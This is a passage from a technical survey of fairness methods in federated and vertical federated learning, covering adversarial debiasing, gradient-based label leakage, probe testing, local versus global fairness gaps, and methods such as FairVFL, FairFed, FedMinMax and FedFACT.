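| Adversary | Insurer | Adversary's loss | |

The encoders are trained to raise the adversary's loss and the mapper to lower it. A developer who minimised the total loss over both would train the mapper to hide sex from the insurer. The adversary would then fail even if *z* still revealed everyone's sex.

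### The cost of the extra messages

Each sensitive attribute adds about 4*EH* numbers to the traffic per batch, where *E* is the batch size and *H* is the length of the protected representation *q*. The factor of 4 arises because *q* goes to the attribute holder twice and a gradient comes back twice. With batches of 32, sex adds 4 × 32 × 32 = 4,096 numbers and age adds 4 × 32 × 64 = 8,192, for a total of 12,288. In the experiment on the Adult census data, with three platforms holding behaviour data, the ordinary exchange of representations and gradients takes 102,400 numbers, so the adversaries add 12%.

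Waiting time grows when other organisations hold the sensitive attributes. An ordinary step needs four messages in sequence, and each attribute adds four more, so a step that handles two attributes one after the other needs twelve. Qi and colleagues acknowledge the extra latency and leave asynchronous communication to future work.

### Results on three datasets

Qi and colleagues divided the Adult data's feature fields at random among three platforms. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, the task was to recognise smiles. One platform held the pictures and another held two labels describing the person's hair. The third dataset, NEWS, consists of clicks, searches and browsing records from Microsoft's services, and the task was news recommendation.

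The FairVFL paper measured fairness by training five attackers to predict gender from the unified representation and reporting the F1 score of their combined guess. A score of about 50% is close to random guessing. The paper compared FairVFL with FairGo, FairSM and FairRec, which need all the data in one place. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs, with a simple neural network for Adult and a recommender called NAML for NEWS.

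| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult gender F1 | CelebA accuracy | CelebA gender F1 | NEWS AUC | NEWS gender F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised, no debiasing | 82.2 | 78.3 | 91.8 | 87.1 | 64.0 | 70.1 |
| FairGo, centralised | 78.0 | 50.9 | 91.0 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 54.1 |
| FairSM, centralised | 77.6 | 50.7 | 90.3 | 52.6 | 60.6 | 54.1 |
| FairRec, centralised | 77.6 | 50.9 | 90.7 | 52.4 | 60.7 | 54.5 |
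| Vertical, no debiasing | 81.5 | 79.1 | 91.9 | 87.3 | 63.9 | 69.7 |
| FairVFL | 76.7 | 50.3 | 90.5 | 51.4 | 60.4 | 53.4 |

FairVFL hides gender about as well as the centralised methods. Its scores are slightly lower, but the differences are much smaller than the variation between runs, which was 5 points on Adult and 8 on CelebA. On Adult, it is about one point less accurate than the centralised fair methods, which is also within the variation. Most of the lost accuracy therefore comes from debiasing rather than from splitting the data between organisations.

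How much task performance drops depends on the measure. On Adult, accuracy falls by 4.7 points, but the F1 score for predicting income barely changes (77.8% before, 77.9% after). On NEWS, AUC falls by 3.5 points, which is a quarter of the recommender's advantage over random ranking (50% AUC).

### More protection leaves less signal

The contrastive weight γ controls how much the attribute holder can learn about customers from *q*. Qi and colleagues tested this by training attackers to infer customers' education and social relations from the protected representations. The attackers learned a lot without contrastive training, but did little better than random guessing at γ = 0.25, the setting used in the main experiments. Gender and age remained well hidden in the final model at that setting. Raising γ as high as 10 protected customers more but left more gender and age information in the unified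 representation.

Suppose *z* suggests that one customer is a man with 90% probability and another with 60% probability. If *q* keeps both figures, adversarial training can correct the first customer's representation more than the second's. But the figures also help the contrastive discriminator distinguish the two customers. To defeat it, the mapper has to replace both figures with "probably a man". At the extreme, it gives everyone the same *q*, and the adversary no longer provides the encoders with a useful gradient.

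Successful debiasing may also undermine the choice of the second candidate. Once *z* no longer reveals sex, customers with similar *q* need not be the same sex. In a batch of 16 men and 16 women, the chance that the second candidate has the same sex would be only 15 in 31, or 48%. The mapper would then learn to make men and women look alike, so the adversary might not detect traces of sex if they returned to *z*.

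### What the server learns from the returned gradients

Contrastive training protects customers from the insurer but not from the server, which receives every local representation. Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium-Driven Vertical Federated Learning with Selective Privacy Protection*, warn that such representations can expose gender or race even when those attributes are unrelated to the task. Debiasing does not necessarily prevent this. In *Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data*, an attacker used the server's combined representations to infer whether a credit applicant was above or below age 25. The attack succeeded about 62% of the time against four baselines, one of which used a server-side adversary; guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

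The server can also learn each customer's sex from the insurer's gradients. Suppose the adversary outputs the probability *D* = σ(*v* · *q*) that a customer is a man, where *v* is its list of weights. As with the bias term in horizontal federation, the gradient contains the difference between this probability and the true label *s*, which is 1 for a man and 0 for a woman:

$$\frac{\partial L^a}{\partial q}=(D-s)\,v$$

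With *v* = (2, −1), three customers might produce these gradients:

| Customer | Adversary's probability of "man" | Gradient sent to the server |
|---|---|---|
| Man | 0.6 | (−0.8, 0.4) |
| Woman | 0.6 | (1.2, −0.6) |
| Woman | 0.4 | (0.8, −0.4) |

In a batch of one man and two women, the man's gradient points one way and the women's point the other. If the server knows the sex of one customer, or which sex is more common in the batch, it can label everyone. Successful debiasing doesn't stop the leak, as in horizontal federation. But here the gradients expose each customer's sex, not only a client's group mix.

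Li, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Label Leakage and Protection in Two-party Split Learning*, showed the same leak for task labels when one organisation holds the features and another holds the labels. One attack uses the length of each gradient, which differs between classes when the model predicts one of them with less confidence. The other uses the gradient's direction. On skin-cancer images, both attacks had an AUC close to 1. The label holder's part of the model was a neural network with several layers, so the vector corresponding to *v* varied between examples, but the direction attack still worked because these vectors always pointed in broadly the same direction. FairVFL's adversary is also a small neural network, so its gradients probably leak in the same way.

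Later attacks need different conditions. *ExPLoit* (2021) uses the gradients the attacker receives to train a stand-in for the label holder's part of the model, and recovered up to 99.96% of labels. *LEA* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) sorts the attacker's own records into clusters, tries every assignment of labels to the clusters, and keeps the one whose gradients best match the real ones. With two sexes, there are only two assignments to try. *LEA* works only if the attacker's records fall naturally into clusters that match the labels.

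*Revisiting Label Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that attacks that infer labels from the encoders' outputs succeed largely because the task matches the natural categories in the data. The attacks' accuracy dropped sharply on tasks without such a match. Moving three layers from the feature holders to the label holder reduced the attacks to random guessing. This argument does not cover the direction attack, which uses gradients.

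The retailer and the video service may also be able to infer sex, because the gradient they receive is the sum of the task gradient and the reversed adversarial gradient. Qi and colleagues set λ to 100 for gender on the Adult data, which could make the adversarial gradient the larger part of that sum.

They suggest protecting the gradients with differential privacy but did not test it. Li and colleagues explain that the usual form of differential privacy doesn't fit because it hides whether a record contributed to a total, whereas here both sides know which customer each gradient belongs to. Their method, Marvell, shapes the noise to make the two classes' gradients hard to tell apart. On the skin-cancer images, adding equal noise in every direction, even in large amounts, left the direction attack with an AUC above 0.9, while Marvell lowered it to about 0.6.

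### Measuring and constraining outcome gaps

FairVFL reports how well attackers predict the sensitive attribute in its experiments, but not the gaps in outcomes between groups. The attackers' performance bounds the demographic parity gap only if they are strong. Measuring an outcome gap directly would require another exchange between the bank and the insurer, because the bank knows who it approved and who repaid, while the insurer knows their sex.

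Liu, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Model Fairness in Vertical Federated Learning*, avoid this problem by letting the server and at least one organisation hold both the labels and the attribute. Their training limits the difference in average loss between the two groups, counting only people with the favourable label, rather than using an adversary to predict sex. Two adjustable multipliers raise the penalty when the difference exceeds the limit. With a small neural network on the Adult data and the strictest limit, the gap in false-positive rates fell from 0.14 to 0.00 and the gap in false-negative rates from 0.19 to 0.11, while accuracy fell from 85.6% to 82.0%. The gap in false-negative rates can remain even when the average losses match, because the constraint does not apply to error rates.

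The number the server returns for each person can reveal the label, although Liu, Fan and colleagues claim it reveals neither the label nor the sensitive attribute. They argue that infinitely many combinations could produce the number and that the other organisations don't know the loss function. But with the paper's linear model, every score starts at zero. The first number is therefore −0.5/*n* for someone who repaid and +0.5/*n* for someone who defaulted, where *n* is the number of people, so its sign reveals the label.

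An applicant's sex can leak once the multipliers change. In the loan example, 300 men and 200 women out of 1,000 applicants repaid. If the multipliers differ by 0.1 in the women's favour, the number for a woman who repaid is scaled by 1/1,000 + 0.1/200 = 0.0015, and the number for a man who repaid is scaled by 1/1,000 − 0.1/300 = 0.00067. If both have the same estimated chance of repaying, her number is 2.25 times as large as his. An attacker can't be certain of an applicant's sex from one number, but can guess better than chance.

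### Giving the other organisations less

*Toward Individual Fairness Without Centralized Data* introduces SCC-VFL, in which a trusted party holds the attribute and the others receive only a noisy summary of it. They use the summary to flag features that may act as proxies for the attribute. Training then varies a person's attribute, along with the features that a stated policy allows to change with it, and penalises the model if its prediction changes. This tests fairness to individuals, so it doesn't measure whether approval or error rates are equal between groups.

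On unevenly divided credit records, 8.2% of predictions flipped in this test with the server-side adversary and 0.12% with SCC-VFL, at nearly equal accuracy. The comparison favours SCC-VFL because it trains directly against such flips and ran for at least 150 passes over the data, compared with at most 80 for the baselines. Attribute inference still succeeded 57.9% of the time. The formal privacy guarantee covers only the noisy summary, not the representations or gradients.

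*A Distributed Fair Machine Learning Framework with Private Demographic Data Protection* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2019) also leaves the demographic data with a third party, which communicates with the developer without revealing it. *Blind Justice* (2018) goes further by encrypting the sensitive attributes, so that no organisation has to see them. The developer and a regulator can then train a fair model, or check an existing one, through secure multi-party computation, a family of protocols for calculating a joint result from private inputs. The regulator can also verify the model's actual decisions, in case the developer completes the fair training and then uses a different model in practice. FairVFL does not address this risk.

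## Has the attribute really been removed, and is the global model fair?

An adversary that does no better than chance at the end of training is weak evidence of fairness. It may be too weak to detect group information that remains in the representation, or it may have trained on one client's records when the gap lies between clients. If the groups actually repay at different rates, a model with a fully invariant representation has to make more mistakes.

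### Testing the representation with a probe

Liang and colleagues checked their adversary with a probe, a new classifier trained to predict the sensitive attribute from a finished encoder's representations. Because the encoder no longer changes, the probe can train until it stops improving.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed why probing matters. They trained networks to predict the sentiment of Twitter messages, or whether a message mentioned another user, while an adversary tried to predict the author's race, gender or age through a gradient reversal layer. They balanced the data so that chance accuracy was 50%, and by the end of training every adversary was within 4 points of chance. Probes with the same architecture and training data as the adversaries still predicted these attributes more accurately.

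| Task and attribute | Probe accuracy, no adversarial training | Probe accuracy, after adversarial training | Demographic parity gap if the probe's guess were the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 12 points |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 26 points |
| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 17 points |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 15 points |

The last column is the score from Madras and colleagues' bound. When the groups are balanced, this score is twice the probe's accuracy minus one. A developer who trusted the adversaries would have expected gaps close to zero.

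The race probe for the sentiment model reached 59.7% instead of 56.0% on 166,000 messages not used in training. Testing on data used in training can therefore understate the leak.

Elazar and Goldberg tried wider adversaries, larger values of λ, and several adversaries at once. The best setting differed between attributes and still left the probe's accuracy 3 to 5 points from chance. With ten adversaries, the network could not learn the main task at all. When they made race correlate with sentiment, as sex correlates with repayment in the loan example, widening the adversary or raising λ increased the leak. Using five adversaries reduced it only from 60.6% to 58.6%.

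They traced part of the leak to rare words, which probably receive too few training updates for the adversary to remove their association with a group. In a federation, an averaged adversary could fail for the same reason on a feature that occurs mainly at one small client.

These were small recurrent networks, but newer methods fail in a similar way. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* compared six earlier methods for learning fair representations, including Madras and colleagues' adversarial method. Several kept the demographic parity gap within a chosen limit on validation data but exceeded it on test data. They failed more often when the downstream task was to predict the sensitive attribute itself.

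If a probe predicts the attribute better than chance, the representation leaks it, but a probe at chance is much weaker evidence that the attribute is gone. Suppose the representation is a single number, which is 0 for every woman and either +1 or −1, equally often, for men. A logistic probe on this number learns a weight of zero, because any other weight would help with half of the men and hurt equally with the other half. It therefore gives everyone the same probability of being a man. But a predictor that approves people whose number is 0 would approve every woman and no man. A probe with a hidden layer, or one given the square of the number, would detect the difference.

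Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, prove a general version of this point. They define a fairness criterion as a comparison of one average, such as the approval rate, between two groups. If the groups' distributions differ at all, a model that satisfies any finite list of criteria still violates some other criterion. That violation can be small, and they show that the worst case shrinks as the list grows, provided the list consists of the directions in which the data vary most. On COMPAS, a dataset of US criminal defendants, the difference between Black and white defendants' records became too small to measure after two such criteria. Several different probes are therefore much better than one, although no number of them amounts to a proof.

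The score also has to weight the groups equally. As in the earlier example of unequal participation, a probe that always guesses the more common group gets high plain accuracy whether or not the representation leaks the attribute. Kairouz and colleagues define a censored representation only relative to a particular adversary and loss, and an adversary that makes hard guesses would miss any leak too small to make the rarer group more likely than the common one. Averaging the probe's accuracy over the two groups avoids the problem if the developer also weights the groups equally when training the probe.

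### A guarantee for new data

The 2025 paper proposes FRG, a method that aims to control the demographic parity gap for every possible predictor, on people outside the training set. The user chooses a limit ε on this gap and a failure probability δ.

1. The developer splits the data into two parts. In the experiments, 90% of the training records went to the first part and 10% to the second.
2. Using the first part, the method searches for an encoder that keeps as much information as possible while appearing to satisfy the limit. It inflates its estimate of the gap during the search, because reusing the same records makes the estimate too optimistic.
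3. The developer freezes this encoder and trains a separate adversary on the first part.
4. The adversary guesses the attribute of everyone in the second part, and the developer computes a confidence interval for the difference between groups in how often it guesses "man".
5. If the whole interval lies within ε of zero, the method returns the encoder. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the second part holds 500 men and 500 women, and the adversary guesses "man" for 52% of the men and 49% of the women. The difference is 3 points, with a standard error of about 3.2 points. With δ = 0.1, the interval runs from −2.2 to 8.2 points, so the encoder passes if the limit is 10 points but not if it is 8. With 5,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the upper end would be 4.6 points.

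The method does not try another encoder after one fails, because repeated testing would invalidate the guarantee. This matters in federated learning, where training produces a new model every round. If ten unfair models each have a 10% chance of passing an independent test, there is about a 65% chance that at least one passes.

In experiments on census, health insurance and income data, with 20 training runs per setting and δ = 0.1, FRG kept the gap within the limit at least 90% of the time and returned a solution at least 90% of the time. FARE, an earlier certified method, also stayed within the limits, but its certified bounds were often several times larger than the limit.

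The guarantee assumes an optimal adversary, which the experiments only approximate. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for a badly trained adversary, so the leaking encoder in the example above would pass a test that uses the logistic probe. The theory also assumes that future people come from the same distribution as the test records. This assumption fails when a new client joins the federation or an existing one grows.

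### Fair at every client, unfair overall

Even a perfect probe can miss a gap if each client uses it only on its own records. The northern and southern banks had such a gap, of 24 points. The gap can be much larger, even if there are only two clients with 1,000 customers each and each client approves its own female and male customers at the same rate.

| | Client A | Client B | Both clients |
|---|---|---|---|
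| Women | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Women approved | 720 (80%) | 20 (20%) | 740 (74%) |
| Men | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Men approved | 80 (80%) | 180 (20%) | 260 (26%) |

Both local demographic parity gaps are zero, and the global gap is 48 points. When the local gaps are zero, the global gap between two clients is a product:

$$\text{global gap}=|r_A-r_B|\times|w_A-m_A|$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the clients' approval rates, and $w_A$ and $m_A$ are the shares of all women and of all men who are customers of A. In the example, the gap is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. It disappears only if the clients approve at the same rate or serve the same mix of women and men.

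The local adversaries in LG-FedAvg and RESFL cannot detect this kind of gap because each trains only on its own client's records. LG-FedAvg's local encoders don't help, for the same reason.

*Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning* (2023) proves that in general no weighted sum of the clients' local gaps equals the global gap, and illustrates this with Simpson's paradox. The global gap can even favour the opposite group. For example, if client A approved 85% of men and 75% of women, and client B approved 25% of men and 15% of women, both would favour men by 10 points. But if client A had 90% of the women and 10% of the men, the federation would approve 69% of women and 31% of men overall.

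*Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) describes when local and global fairness agree. It measures unfairness by mutual information, the number of bits a decision reveals about a person's sex. Global disparity is what the decision reveals by itself, and local disparity is what it reveals to someone who already knows the client. The paper divides these quantities into three parts and gives an example that isolates each one.

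| Part | Example with two equal-sized clients | Local disparity | Global disparity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique | Women and men spread evenly; both clients approve only men | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Redundant | One client 90% women, the other 90% men; the model approves everyone at the second and nobody at the first | 0 | 0.53 bits |
| Masked | Women and men spread evenly; the model approves only men at one client and only women at the other | 1 bit | 0 |

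Local disparity is the sum of the unique and masked parts, and global disparity is the sum of the unique and redundant parts. Local debiasing therefore cannot affect the redundant part. In the counterexample with 74% and 26%, the global disparity is 0.17 bits, all of it redundant. Hamman and Dutta show that the same results hold when each client adapts the model to its own data, which covers LG-FedAvg's separate encoders.

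The masked case is unfair to each client's customers, and it is also fragile. If the client that approves only men grew to twice the size of the other, the model would approve 67% of men and 33% of women overall.

Their experiments on the Adult census data support the theory. They trained a model with FedAvg on two clients and varied how women, who make up about a third of the data, were divided between them. When women made up about a third of each client's data, most of the disparity was unique, so local and global measurements agreed. As the split became more uneven, the unique part shrank and the redundant and masked parts grew.

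Zeng, Chen and Lee (2021), in *Improving Fairness via Federated Learning*, prove that federated training, which combines models repeatedly, can achieve better fairness than training a fair classifier at each client and combining the results once. They also show that fair training based on FedAvg still has a strictly worse trade-off between accuracy and fairness than training on pooled data.

Researchers disagree about whether the local or global gap deserves priority. Most early work on group fairness aimed at the global gap. *LoGoFair* (2025) argues that local fairness is indispensable because clients use the model in their own environments. A bank's regulator would probably examine that bank's customers, while someone studying the model's effect on the whole population would need the global figure. Recent methods let the developer set a separate limit on each gap. *The Cost of Local and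 Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (Duan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) calculates the minimum accuracy a federation must give up to meet both limits, including for tasks with more than two classes.

### What invariance costs when base rates differ

A group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive label, such as the share of women who repay. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove that different base rates force a fair model to make errors. If $\mathrm{Err}_0$ and $\mathrm{Err}_1$ are the error rates in the two groups, then

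$$\mathrm{Err}_0+\mathrm{Err}_1\;\ge\;\text{difference in base rates}-\text{demographic parity gap}$$

A model that makes no mistakes in a group has an approval rate equal to the group's base rate. Each mistake changes the number of approvals by one, so the approval rate and the base rate can differ by at most the error rate. If two groups have similar approval rates but very different base rates, their error rates must therefore add up to at least the gap between the base rates minus the gap between the approval rates.

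Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women repay. Exact demographic parity requires equal approval rates, so the two groups' error rates add up to at least 0.20, and at least one group has an error rate of 10% or more. If the model approves 20% of each group, it refuses at least 10% of all men who would have repaid and approves at least 10% of all women who will default. If it approves 30% of each group, it can make no errors on men but is wrong about at least 20% of women. Allowing a gap of 5 points between the approval rates lowers the minimum total error to 0.15, and a gap of 20 points lowers it to zero.

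The bound counts both groups equally, whatever their size. If women were only 10% of the applicants, the model that is wrong about 20% of them could still have an overall error of 2%. A developer who looks only at overall accuracy would not see that the errors that come with parity fall on women.

No encoder, adversary or training schedule can get below this minimum, but real models are usually far above it. Zhao and Gordon trained a network on the Adult data, where 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn over $50,000, and varied the adversarial weight.

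| Adversarial weight | Demographic parity gap | Sum of error rates | Minimum sum at that gap | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 0.189 | 0.275 | 0.008 | 0.157 |
| 0.1 | 0.190 | 0.278 | 0.007 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 0.113 | 0.286 | 0.084 | 0.162 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.295 | 0.165 | 0.166 |
| 50 | 0.028 | 0.360 | 0.169 | 0.201 |

A weight of 5 removed most of the gap and added less than one error per 100 people. The increase was small because the ordinary model already made many mistakes, and training could exchange some of them for others. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 errors per 100 people and narrowed the gap by less than half a point. The minimum error required by the base rates hardly changed between those two settings, so the base rates do not explain the additional errors.

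A federation that wants both local and global parity may have to accept more error than one that wants only global parity. Suppose that the model in the two-client example is perfect, approving exactly the people who repay. Imposing global parity alone then requires the error rates for women and men to add up to at least 0.74 − 0.26 = 0.48, an average of 24%. If each client must also treat its own women and men alike, both clients have to approve the same share of customers, although 80% repay at A and only 20% at B. The same reasoning, applied to clients instead of groups, gives an average error of at least 30%. In experiments on the Adult and COMPAS data, *FedFACT* (2025) also found that tightening the local limit while holding the global one fixed lowered accuracy.

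Requiring equalized odds as well as invariance sacrifices more predictive power than requiring invariance alone, and Matsui Smola and Smola calculate how much. For a yes-or-no decision such as a loan approval, let ε be the demographic parity gap and ρ the larger of the gaps between groups in false positive and false negative rates. In each group, the difference between the approval rates of repayers and defaulters is at most (ε + ρ) divided by the difference in base rates between the groups. With base rates of 0.30 and 0.10 and both gaps at 0.02, it is at most 0.04/0.20 = 0.2. Such a model might approve 50% of repayers and 30% of defaulters, which is of little use to a bank. They also trained encoders with an adversary and with two other methods on three datasets. All stayed within the limit and most fell well short of it, so these methods lost more predictive power than the fairness criteria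 required.

### When the optimum in LG-FedAvg's proposition cannot exist

Liang and colleagues assume that a solution exists in which the representation is independent of sex and the predictor does as well as any predictor that uses the whole application. The model's decisions would then satisfy demographic parity and match those of the best classifier. By the base-rate bound, this is impossible whenever that classifier's error rates for men and women add up to less than the difference in base rates. For example, if the base rates are 0.30 and 0.10 and the best classifier is wrong about 8% of men and 5% of women, its error rates add up to 0.13, which is less than the difference of 0.20.

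The same assumption implies a stricter condition. If the representation supports the best possible predictions, each person's true probability of repaying, given the application, can be calculated from it. Because the representation is independent of sex, the average of these probabilities must be the same for women and men. But if sex adds no information about repayment beyond what the application contains, each group's average equals its base rate, and the base rates differ. The solution can therefore exist only if sex still helps to predict repayment once the whole application is known. This happens, for example, when the application contains no information about repayment, in which case giving everyone the same representation satisfies the proposition but is useless.

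The relevant base rates are each client's own. In the two-client example, women and men repay at the same rate within each bank, so the base rates do not rule out the solution at either bank.

### What to measure, and how to do it without pooling attributes

Computing the global gap requires only totals across clients. Ezzeldin and colleagues do this in two steps with secure aggregation. For demographic parity, the server first obtains the total numbers of women and men and sends them to the clients. Each client then divides its number of approved women by the total number of women, subtracts the same fraction for men, and sends the masked result. Client A's contribution is 720/1,000 − 80/1,000 = 0.64, and client B's is 20/1,000 − 180/1,000 = −0.16. They sum to the global gap, 0.48. The server learns neither client's group mix. A phone with one user has no local gap, but it still contributes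 to the sum.

This secure sum, like any other, needs more than two clients. It also hides which group has the lower accuracy. If the clients send masked counts instead, the server learns each group's rates across the federation, which is more useful for an audit but reveals slightly more information.

The clients can freeze the encoder and train a probe by federated averaging. Training the probe is ordinary minimisation, so it avoids the cycling of adversarial training, although client drift remains. Under LG-FedAvg, each client runs its own encoder. The probe's updates reveal a client's group mix just as an adversary's do, so they need the same protection.

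The following measurements would address the questions above. Each should be made on records not used in training and reported with a confidence interval.

| What to measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Accuracy of several new probes, averaged over groups | Federated averaging with a frozen encoder; then secure sums of correct guesses and group sizes |
| Global demographic parity gap | Secure sums of people and approvals in each group |
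| Global equalized odds gap, and error rate of each group | The same sums, split by true label |
| Base rate of each group, to calculate the minimum error | Secure sums of people and positive labels in each group |
| Local gaps | Each client calculates its own; a secure sum counts how many exceed the limit |
| Share of each group without attribute labels or from clients that do not take part | An outside estimate, such as a census, since the clients cannot supply it |

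## How does adversarial training compare with other ways to make a federated model fair?

Developers can narrow a global fairness gap without adversarial training. Some methods change the weight given to each client or group. Others limit the gap directly, adjust the finished model's decisions, or generate artificial examples of a group that a client lacks. Most of these methods correct one predictor, whereas an adversary trained on the representation can also reduce the gap in predictors later built on it.

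### Changing how much clients and groups count

FairFed leaves debiasing to the clients, who can use any method on their own records, and changes only the weights in the server's average. Ezzeldin and colleagues update the weight of client *k* in each round by

$$\bar\omega_k \leftarrow \bar\omega_k-\beta\left(\Delta_k-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i}\Delta_i\right)$$

Here $\Delta_k$ is the distance between client *k*'s local fairness gap and the global gap, *K* is the number of clients, and β controls how quickly the weights move. Suppose three clients have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the global gap is 0.20, and the local gaps are 0.18, 0.10 and 0.02. The distances are 0.02, 0.10 and 0.18, with an average of 0.10. With β = 1, the new weights are 0.58, 0.30 and 0.12.

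The client with the smallest local gap loses the most weight. The idea is that only clients whose own records show the global problem can correct it by local debiasing. But the rule doesn't help the northern and southern banks. Neither has a local gap, so their distances from the global gap are equal and their weights never change.

Ezzeldin and colleagues tested their method, FairFed, on logistic regression models with 20 random seeds. When they divided the groups very unevenly between clients, the equal opportunity gap on the Adult census data fell from 0.174 with FedAvg to 0.017 with FairFed. The best method that used only local debiasing reached 0.052, and FedFB, Zeng and colleagues' method of adjusting group weights, reached 0.019. On COMPAS, FairFed lowered the gap from 0.065 to 0.037 at best. FairFed therefore reduced the gap by 90% on Adult and 43% on COMPAS, although the paper's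 text gives 93% and 50%. Accuracy fell by 0.5 points on Adult and 1.3 on COMPAS. With an even split, FairFed with reweighted records did no better than reweighting alone.

The gains were smaller when the data was divided more naturally, among 51 clients representing the 50 US states and Puerto Rico. The gap between white and non-white people in an income prediction task fell from 0.062 to 0.050. Local reweighting without FairFed widened it to 0.066.

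FairFed discloses little to the server, which gets the global gap, the global accuracy and the average distance through the secure sums already described, but no client's own figures.

FedMinMax gives weights to groups instead of clients. Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2021), in *Federating for Learning Group Fair Models*, train a model *h* to solve

$$\min_{h}\;\max_{\mu}\;\sum_a \mu_a\, r_a(h)$$

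where $r_a$ is the average loss for group *a* and the weights $\mu_a$ add up to one. They call the player that chooses μ an adversary, but it is only a list of numbers on the server, and it never tries to guess anyone's sex. Suppose 80% of the records belong to men, the average loss is 0.3 for men and 0.5 for women, and the server takes a step of size 0.5.

1. The weights start at the groups' shares, 0.8 and 0.2.
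2. The server adds 0.5 × 0.3 to the men's weight and 0.5 × 0.5 to the women's, giving 0.95 and 0.45.
3. It subtracts 0.2 from each so that they add up to one again, giving 0.75 and 0.25.
4. In the next round, clients multiply the loss on each man's record by 0.75/0.8 = 0.94 and on each woman's by 0.25/0.2 = 1.25.

With FedMinMax, a phone with one user needs no data on the other sex, which avoids the problem of a local adversary that always gives the same answer. FedMinMax also avoids client drift, because every client takes exactly one step on all its data in each round. Papadaki and colleagues prove that it produces the same model as centralised training. However, it gives up the multiple local steps per round that reduce communication in federated averaging.

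In a synthetic test with 40 clients that each held data from one group, FedMinMax lowered the worst group's Brier score, a measure of prediction error, from 0.483 to 0.451, but raised the best group's score by more, from 0.219 to 0.309. On clothing photographs, where the groups were ten categories of clothing, the worst category's score fell from 0.463 to 0.309 with little loss for the next two. FedMinMax's objective limits the worst group's error, not the gap in approval rates between groups, so that gap can remain large.

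Clients must disclose more than in FairFed. Each client sends its loss for every group in its data, and the server needs group counts to combine the losses. A phone that reports a loss for only one group reveals its owner's sex. The clients could hide this by sending only masked sums of losses and counts, as in the previous section's audit.

### Limiting the gap during or after training

Constrained optimisation sets a limit on the gap between groups and raises a penalty while the model exceeds it. *FedFACT* does this with one set of multipliers for the global gap and another for each client's local gap. The multipliers determine how heavily each kind of mistake counts for each group in the classification loss that clients train on. Each client also keeps a local model and blends its predictions with the shared model's.

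A second version of FedFACT leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its decisions. For demographic parity between two groups, the most accurate fair rule is a pair of thresholds. If $p_m$ and $p_w$ are the shares of men and women in the federation, a bank approves

$$\text{a man if}\;\;\hat p>\frac12+\frac{t}{2p_m},\qquad \text{a woman if}\;\;\hat p>\frac12-\frac{t}{2p_w}$$

where $\hat p$ is the applicant's estimated probability of repaying and *t* is a number that the clients choose together. With equal groups and *t* = 0.08, the thresholds are 0.58 for men and 0.42 for women. If 80% of applicants are men, they are 0.55 and 0.30, because moving the smaller group's threshold affects fewer people. A local limit adds a further shift at each client.

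This version requires little communication, since clients exchange only the multipliers. But the bank must know each applicant's sex when it decides, and the representation stays as biased as before. Someone who builds a fraud detector on the same encoder would have to correct that model separately.

FedFACT's experiments compared both versions with other methods, using two clients for COMPAS and five for Adult. The table gives averages over five runs for demographic parity, with both of FedFACT's limits set to 0.01.

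| Method | Adult accuracy | Adult global gap | Adult largest local gap | COMPAS accuracy | COMPAS global gap | COMPAS largest local gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.5% | 0.177 | 0.231 | 69.7% | 0.277 | 0.359 |
| FairFed | 80.7% | 0.098 | 0.143 | 59.4% | 0.101 | 0.102 |
| FedFB | 81.9% | 0.075 | 0.117 | 58.1% | 0.088 | 0.098 |
| FedFACT, during training | 82.0% | 0.001 | 0.040 | 61.2% | 0.041 | 0.073 |
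| FedFACT, after training | 82.7% | 0.013 | 0.027 | 67.3% | 0.014 | 0.064 |

Adjusting decisions after training did best overall, and it kept most of FedAvg's accuracy on COMPAS. The gaps still exceeded the 0.01 limit in most cases, which *FedFACT* attributes to the small number of records. On a second split of Adult, where the relation between sex and income varied between clients, the accuracy loss rose from 1.8 to 4 points.

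A method's results can also differ widely between studies. FairFed lost 10 points of accuracy on COMPAS in this table, but under 2 points in Ezzeldin and colleagues' experiments, which selected models for equal opportunity instead of demographic parity.

During training, each client sends the server its contribution to the global gap along with its model update. If a client is a phone with one user, the sign of that contribution can reveal the user's sex, much as an adversary's bias term can. *FedFACT* suggests adding differential privacy or encryption. A secure sum would be enough, because the server needs only the total.

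### Generating examples of the missing group

*AFed* gives each client artificial representations of people it has no data on. It also trains a network, the attribute head, to predict sex from the representation. Both the encoder and the attribute head are trained to lower the error in this prediction, whereas adversarial debiasing trains the encoder to raise it.

An encoder trained only on the task tends to discard information about gender that it doesn't need, so women's and men's representations overlap and the generator cannot learn what distinguishes them. In a test on celebrity photographs without the attribute head, the artificial examples for one gender landed among real examples of both. With the attribute head, the real representations separated into four regions, one for each combination of gender and task label, and the artificial ones fell in the correct regions.

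The fairness comes from a separate penalty on the predictor.

1. The client takes the representation of a real person, say a man, and generates one for a woman.
2. It blends the two, with a random share of each.
3. It penalises the predictor if the output changes as the blend moves from one to the other.

The total change along that path equals the demographic parity gap. If the average prediction is 0.36 at the women's end and 0.62 at the men's end, the gap is 0.26. The theorem uses the absolute value of the change, but the printed training objective leaves it out. A developer should restore the absolute value, because otherwise training on a client with mostly one group could reward a gap in the other direction.

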